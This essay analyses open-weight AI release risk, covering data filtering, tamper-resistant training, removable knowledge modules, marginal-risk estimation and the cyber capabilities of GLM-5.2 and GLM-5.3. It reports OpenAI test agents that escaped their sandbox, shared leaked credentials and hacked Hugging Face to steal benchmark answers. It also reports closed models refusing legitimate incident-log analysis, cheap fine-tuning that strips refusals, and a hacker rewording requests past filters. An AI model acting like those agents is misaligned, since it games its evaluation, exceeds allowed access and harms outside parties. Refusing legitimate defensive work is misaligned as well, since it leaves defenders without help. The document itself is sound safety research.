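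Later work suggests that filtering could become stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so that a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, with the filtered model matching an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

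Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine but went beyond filtering. At intervals during pre-training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much later training on medical articles to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

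A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. A search tool could also supply a model with such information.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, made supplying the filtered-out text in a prompt less effective. It trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles the model's internal signals, which makes the text harder to use. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected the model better than either method alone, but no combination held up when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing text.

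Anyone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. It could still help someone who doesn't understand the paper or doesn't know which of a hundred papers matters. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than novices, and models may likewise search better in subjects they were trained on. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than a model trained on the subject. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

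Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to obey a harmful request, whereas a rare scientific fact comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

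Even for facts, how well filtering works depends on how it is done. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective, but developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that work directly with genes or proteins. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that later training on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities. No unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists, so nobody knows how the retrained model compares with one.

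### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer who already has a finished model can't filter its training data without starting again. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to protect such a model with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning on a copy of the model, measures how much hazardous knowledge has returned, and adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack will achieve less. The aim is to find the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

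λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after simulated tampering. L_TR is a penalty for hazardous knowledge in the tampered copy, and L_retain is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities in the original. The two λ values set how much each penalty counts. Without L_retain, the developer could minimize the penalty by replacing the model's weights with random numbers.

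The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions as wrong as possible, but this disrupted only the first few steps of the simulated attack before the attacker recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the tampered copy for spreading its guesses evenly over the possible next words, and the effect lasted for the whole simulated attack.

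The researchers applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and tested it against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25.

| Subject | Hazardous questions: no safeguard | TAR, before tampering | TAR, after tampering | Ordinary questions: no safeguard | Ordinary questions: TAR |
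|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

An older unlearning method also scored low in biology at first, at 31.2, but its score rose to 64.9 after tampering. TAR kept the knowledge out of reach far better, but it lowered scores on ordinary questions by an average of 10.6 points. A company would find it hard to accept that loss in a product that competes with other free models.

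TAR has done worse in other researchers' tests. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because two earlier groups had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method, and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Tampering could raise all 21 models above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests.

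The published TAR model reduced the worst result by 0.12. But it scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. About 0.08 of that drop came from answering in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly with one and not at all with the other two. Six other defences also failed to combine lasting protection with a useful model. These tests measured refusal, so they aren't evidence against filtering, which works by keeping knowledge out of a model.

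### Putting hazardous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces a model that nobody, including vaccine researchers, can use for advanced virology. A developer who wants to serve both the public and approved specialists would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, that would serve both groups with one training run. The software company AE Studio led the work with researchers from Anthropic.

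GRAM adds a small group of extra units, called a module, to each layer of the network for every hazardous subject. With four subjects, the layer works like this:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here x is the data entering the layer, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the core, which holds general knowledge, learns from it only part of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete before releasing the weights.

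The team tested this on a model with 800 million parameters, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and had little effect on general performance. One training run gave 16 versions of the model, since each of the four modules could be kept or deleted.

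GRAM did better than filtering when the team removed the labels from half the training data. Ordinary filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module already specialises in such text and absorbs much of what the model learns. GRAM's performance on the hazardous subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. This could be a major advantage because real training data contains many documents without correct labels.

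The evidence for durability is more limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about 0.5 million tokens of training, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that a more determined attacker would recover some of it. As they increased the model's size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the protection improved relative to a complete model of the same size, but the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure that it ever will.

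The GRAM team also did not test what happens when a developer turns the base model into an assistant, which could spread the knowledge again. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this with a design that many large open models already use. These models divide some layers into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. The method sends hazardous material to chosen experts throughout training, including the later stages, and the developer removes those experts from the public version. The paper reports that the hazardous knowledge did not return during the later training.

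According to AE Studio, Dario Amodei cited GRAM in his July post on open weights as a promising way to make open models safer. The approach would also suit companies that sell access, because they could publish the reduced model and charge approved customers for the full one.

### Why durability is hard to measure

A safeguard has to withstand every possible attack, and researchers can test only some of them. A model that withstands fine-tuning at one setting may fail at another, or when someone changes it in a different way. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the testers missed something. Casper and colleagues find that researchers often report that their own defences resist thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers have found that the best defences added after training last only several hundred steps.

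The units used to measure a safeguard's durability are hard to compare. One training step may use 16 examples or 160, so two safeguards that both last 500 steps could differ tenfold in how much data it takes to break them. Researchers also count tokens, computing time and money, but expert knowledge may be the scarcest resource.

The tests can be misleading too. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard biology test, so they removed the questions that models could guess. Tampering may also make a model agree to every harmful request but leave it too incompetent to help. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, heavy fine-tuning cut a model's general score from 59% to 18%.

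Developers have published little that would help show whether safeguards survive release. Casper and colleagues checked the documents for ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025. The documents for six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only those for OpenAI's gpt-oss included results from hostile fine-tuning done before release. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

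Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which concern tracing models after release. Tracing can help investigators, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a model. The most important problem for the release decision is whether any safeguard can make tampering expensive enough to deter people, given that thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars. If good data is the main obstacle to tampering, filtering could be valuable even though computing power is cheap. A second problem, almost as important, is whether a filtered model becomes as dangerous as an unfiltered one once it has a search tool. A third is the lack of realistic tests, which developers can already act on by testing tampered copies of their models, as the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework recommends.

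### Whether filtering can work for hacking

Biology suits filtering fairly well because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised and appears in a small share of documents. A model can lack that knowledge and still write letters, summarise contracts or repair software. Hacking skill overlaps much more with abilities that customers want. A model has to recognise security flaws to fix them, and the same ability can help an attacker find them. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question for filtering, and Anthropic says that entangled abilities in general are the deeper problem for GRAM too.

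The cybersecurity experiments so far don't settle the question. The GRAM team trained the model's cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers. TAR's cybersecurity score came from multiple-choice questions. Both experiments show that a developer can reduce a model's knowledge of the subject, but neither tested whether the model could still break into a computer.

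GLM-5.3 is a reason to doubt that filtering would be enough. Removing hacking manuals from its original training data would not have removed what it learned later by practising on security flaws. A developer could leave that practice out of the public version's training, or try to confine its effects to a removable module, but general training in programming would probably still improve the model's hacking.

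Missing knowledge is also easier to replace in computing than in biology. Much of the world's source code and technical documentation is public, and a model can try an attack on a test machine and immediately see whether it worked, whereas trying to make a biological virus takes a laboratory, materials and weeks of skilled work. Filtering training data could still remove knowledge of particular attack techniques and make a model less useful to beginners. But if a model is already very good at programming, giving maintainers time to fix their software before the model is released is likely to protect more people than filtering.

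## How much a release adds to what attackers already have

When a model's safeguards fail, attackers can use all of its capabilities, but these may add little to what they can already do. Criminals already have older open models, ordinary hacking tools and each other's advice. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with these. Many developers and critics now argue in terms of marginal risk, but they disagree about what to compare a new model with.

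### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, whose 2024 paper listed the five properties of open weights, also proposed a method for estimating marginal risk. Suppose a developer wants to know what its new model would add to the threat from ransomware gangs, criminals who lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. The developer would work through six steps:

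1. Identify the threat. The developer imagines a gang of five people who can program a little, have $5,000 a month to spend and attack hospitals. They would use the model to turn newly published software flaws into working attacks.
2. Assess the existing risk. Gangs attacked hospitals long before language models existed. This one can already buy attack tools, pay for stolen passwords and download last year's open models.
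3. Assess the existing defences. Hospitals can install repairs, keep backups and watch their networks for intruders, though many do these things slowly or badly.
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds. Ideally, two groups with the gang's skills would attack the same test network, one with the new model and one with only the existing tools.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. If the model shortens the time from a published flaw to a working attack from two weeks to two days, the developer needs to know whether hospitals could install repairs that quickly.
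6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The developer might be assuming, for example, that the gang can rent a large enough server and that the test network resembles a real hospital's.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. But they thought the added risk was already considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators made the pictures easy to produce and victims had few defences.

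Developers often get the first step wrong by leaving the attacker vague. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and available time. These details can greatly change the estimate of how much a release adds. A model that adds nothing to a state intelligence agency's abilities could transform those of the five-person gang.

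### How small additions accumulate

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 objects that a series of releases can each add little and still add up to a large increase. If each of n releases raises the risk by a share r of its previous level, the total increase is:

(1 + r)ⁿ − 1

Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total (1.05¹⁰ − 1). DeepSeek compares each new model with existing open-weight ones, which doesn't capture this cumulative increase.

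The real total could be lower, because two models with the same abilities add little more than one, and because defences also improve. If better defences cut the risk by 3% between releases, ten releases would raise it by only about 20%. The total could also be higher if one release lets attackers do something that none of the earlier models could.

A developer could avoid the problem by comparing each model with what attackers could do on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025. But then the tenth developer might have to withhold a model because of what the other nine had published, even though those models would still be available. Marginal risk is a sensible way to measure what one release will change, but a government would want to know how much danger a general policy of releasing models has created, and marginal risk measures that poorly.

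Even a single comparison requires people to agree on what attackers would have done without the model. Zhang notes that this is often difficult because nobody can observe it directly.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI made one of the most thorough attempts to measure marginal risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It assumed a skilled, well-funded attacker and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It fine-tuned one copy on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. It trained another copy on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

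OpenAI then compared these copies with o3, one of its closed models, and with open-weight models from other developers. Both copies did worse than o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety policy, so it concluded that gpt-oss was below that level too. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it was not substantially more capable than the best of them. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

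The biology scores were close together. On practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. When many models score near the top of a test, it is hard to tell from their scores which would help an attacker more.

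The comparison with o3 is useful because it sets a limit that stays fixed when a rival publishes a stronger model, although it depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The comparison with other open models uses a baseline that changes as stronger models are released, which Özcan and colleagues criticised.

### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

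AISI measured this in two ways. In the first, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen of the tasks needed only a technical background, while the eight hardest would usually take someone with at least ten years of experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

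AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model even when it was released.

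The open models were much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices. AISI compared cost per task only on tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

| Model | One full run on the simulated network | Each task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |

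For $850, an attacker could afford 10 runs with either Claude model, 18 with GLM-5.2 or 714 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running a cheap model many times helps if it occasionally succeeds, because the attacker needs only one success, but not if it can never get past a certain step. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model would probably do worse against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and a determined attacker would. AISI also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump closed models made in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

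### What GLM-5.2 would help with

How far open models trail closed ones matters less to attackers if the closed models refuse to help them. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's attack tasks or sensitive biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. An attacker without a way around Anthropic's safeguards would therefore have found GLM-5.2 more useful than the stronger Opus 4.7.

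CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a more mixed pattern of refusals. The agency downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws and stated no malicious purpose. CAISI regarded even these results as a lower limit on misuse, because it had not altered the weights.

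CAISI also compared the models' abilities, with the closed models' outer filters switched off. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model gets partial credit for each stage of an attack it completes. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 across all its hacking tests, as AISI had on its separate tasks. GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability, at about the level of GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

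Attackers can also misuse closed models. Researchers at the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that got around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. The marginal risk of an open model is smaller if attackers could get the same help from a poorly guarded closed one. But the developer of a closed model can fix the weakness or block the account, so attackers can't count on keeping that help.

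### GLM-5.3 and the return of Mythos-level attacks

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap in the ability to build attacks. According to scores Z.ai published at the launch, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 got 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 got 83.8%. On ExploitGym, which tests building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

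*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's comparison between GLM-5.3 and the older Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in April. In 410 attempts at the ExploitBench flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

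Anthropic's researchers also tried GLM-5.3 on current software. In one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from a known Chrome flaw in eight hours for $20.40. These were single sessions run by experts, so they don't show how often a beginner would succeed.

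Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these methods worked on the Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also made a copy of GLM-5.3 that refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%. Making the copy cost about $4,400, and Anthropic thought an experienced team could do it for $1,200. Other people had published altered versions within days of the release. The safety training that Z.ai added during its two-week delay therefore made little difference to a determined attacker.

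CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 12 days before Anthropic's. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best American scores were 100% and 44.4%.

Vonk explains that these results look so different from Anthropic's because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted every attempt and gave credit only for complete attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 12% on ExploitBench by Anthropic's count, 54.4% in Z.ai's announcement and 61.1% in CAISI's evaluation. The findings are compatible, because GLM-5.3 had roughly matched a closed model from April, and the best closed models had improved since then.

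Evaluations by two other organizations support Anthropic's main finding. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good at building attacks as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

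Epoch AI estimated a longer gap between open and closed models than CAISI did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's score, which combines several hacking tests, and found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Who measured | Open-weight models | Months behind the best closed models in hacking |
|---|---|---|
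| AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Estimates like these depend on the choice of tests and on which closed model counts as a match. They also measure the lag from a closed model's release, although developers have stronger models internally before then and may never give the public full access to them. Still, the range of four to seven months is precise enough for software maintainers to plan around. When they learn what a new closed model can do, they should expect anyone to be able to download something similar within about half a year.

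### Whether the cost of running a model holds attackers back

In April, before GLM-5.3 existed, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that few attackers could use a model like Mythos even if someone published it. He pointed out that an attacker would need the weights, software that lets the model use tools, and a great deal of computing power. He guessed that such a model might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. He thought it would make the best attackers better without giving every teenager a devastating weapon.

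He offered these numbers only to show his reasoning, and GLM-5.3 turned out to need far less. Like GLM-5.2, it fits on one eight-chip server, which costs $768 a day at $4 per chip per hour. The five-person gang with $5,000 a month could rent one for six days, or pay by the token at a few dollars per task. Cost still keeps out some people but no longer limits these abilities to well-funded groups.

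Lambert had also expected a useful delay of 6 to 18 months between when a closed laboratory develops an ability and when an open model reproduces it. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although Anthropic must have had the model for some time before the announcement. He was right to separate hacking from general ability. He expected open models to stay closer to the frontier in programming than in most other work, because developers can learn a lot about programming from public code.

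### What attackers have actually done

Test scores show what a model could contribute to an attack, but real attacks also depend on whether criminals use the model, whether it works outside the test, and whether the victim has installed recent security updates. In June 2026, soon after GLM-5.2 came out, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that many of the real-world AI-made attacks people were finding weren't very good. On 6 October, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Lambert still found little public evidence of serious attacks.

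On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

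The rise began just after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that the release caused it. Around the same time, closed models improved, the software for running AI agents got better, and criminals learned from each other. The resold accounts also show that some attackers were using models whose weights nobody had published. Without open models, more attackers might have bought stolen access, or used older tools and attacked fewer people. Nobody has published a count of how many attacks used each model.

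Such a count would be hard to make. A victim sees the intruder's traffic and perhaps the malicious program, but these seldom show which model wrote the program. Investigators might find out if they seized the attacker's server or the attacker left records behind. Developers of closed models can trace attacks to their models more easily because the requests pass through their own machines. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies who used Claude to run large parts of their attacks. The public record therefore probably undercounts attacks that used open weights, and a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there were none.

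A release may also add to risk without making new kinds of attack possible. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most of the criminal economy. Gangs have to break in, stay hidden, move through the victim's network and collect the money, and a privately run model could help a little with each step. One person could supervise several AI agents, each attacking a different victim. Familiar attacks would then become more frequent, much as Britain's security centre described. That increase would count as marginal risk in Kapoor and colleagues' sense, since a hospital that can handle one attempted break-in a week may not be able to handle twenty.

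The fifth step of their method, which considers how easily people can defend themselves, is more encouraging here. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all of these attacks, much of the added risk falls on organisations that have not taken them. But these include many small hospitals, schools and local governments, which often lack the staff to take them.

Open image generators are easier to connect to real harm. People have used them to make fake sexual images of others without their consent, and Lambert, who generally supports open models, thinks image models crossed that line long ago. The model produces the harmful image itself, so there are fewer later steps at which someone could stop the harm.

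### Why biology is different

Researchers can check predictions about hacking against real events within weeks, but biological attacks are so rare that years without one provide little evidence about whether AI has made them more likely. Suppose the chance of an attack in any year is 1%, and a release raises it to 1.5%. The chance of five years passing without an attack would fall only from about 95% to about 93%.

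Developers therefore rely on tests that measure only part of the problem. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions with those of American models, but it measured only whether each model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. SaferAI did test the model's ability, but neither result shows whether a person could use the model's advice to make a dangerous virus.

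Zhang describes three main ways to test for misuse: automated questions, experts who try to get dangerous help from a model, and trials that measure how much better people do with a model than without it. Trials come closest to the fourth step of Kapoor and colleagues' method. But they are slow, and volunteers can't attempt the dangerous task itself, so researchers give them harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

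Even a closed developer with a large safety staff has struggled to determine how much its model would help attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Being unable to rule this out isn't evidence that the model would help them. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons the same month that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

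A developer that releases a model with hacking skills may find out within months how people are misusing it, and can then withhold its next model. Misuse of a model's biology skills might not become clear until there is an outbreak.

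## Whether open weights help defenders and safety researchers

A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help an attacker get in or help an engineer repair the flaws first. The signatories of the July 2026 open letter expected wide access to favour the engineer and to make safeguards easier to build. Dario Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favour the attacker. Also that July, a break-in at Hugging Face gave supporters of open models their best example so far.

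### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models had reduced safeguards and ran on isolated virtual computers without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that agents stuck on these 198 began looking for answers elsewhere. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

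The agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's service for installing software packages, which gave them internet access and a place to leave each other notes. On 10 July, one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had been publicly exposed. By the next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers through previously unknown flaws in how the company processed datasets, trying to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face later concluded that they had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to a summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

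Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, but its staff had to work out what the agents had done. Between 9 and 13 July, the agents took about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover, most of which led nowhere. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that staff first tried to analyze the logs with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

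The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack, decode most of the agents' encrypted commands and identify which credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also meant the company did not have to send the attack data, or the passwords in it, to an outside provider.

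Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) that a closed model had carried out the attack and other closed models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate it, while the open model GLM-5.2 had helped. That is a fair account of the investigation, but Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after its monitoring system had raised the alarm. Hugging Face's business is also built on sharing open models, and it has the hardware and staff, which most hospitals lack, to run a model as large as GLM-5.2 at short notice.

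Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Approved access to a closed model could also have solved the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since given Hugging Face a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. But the approval came after the attack, when Hugging Face had already finished much of the work.

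Although GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models in hacking, it was still good enough. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes tests by Semgrep and Graphistry in which the model competed well on particular tasks, such as spotting flaws and investigating incidents. The break-in is therefore good evidence for having capable open models, but weaker evidence for publishing the strongest ones.

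### When filters stop the wrong person

A hacker in Addis Ababa had much less trouble with closed models than Hugging Face did. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how the hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and got what he wanted.

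Hugging Face was using newer models, whose filters may have been stricter. Still, in both cases the filters relied on what people typed, and requests for legitimate security work look much like requests for help with crime. A developer can instead check who the customer is, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their programmes for approved defenders, but nobody can do this for a model that people run privately.

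Uren doubts that any such control will work for long. He expects that people everywhere will eventually have models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their own computers, and he wants governments to concentrate on making systems harder to attack.

### What vetted defenders did with a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving a strong model to defenders first. In April 2026, about 50 organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more in June. In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted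 Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by then.

The partners repair their own products, often without saying so publicly. More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models identified a possible flaw | 37,966 |
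| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |

The figures don't form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. But only about 12% of the reported flaws had been repaired, and a flaw counts as repaired once maintainers release a fix, even if few people have installed it.

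VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company found only 217 flaws marked as fixed and about 1,654 marked as duplicates. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), the security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its numbers without enough detail.

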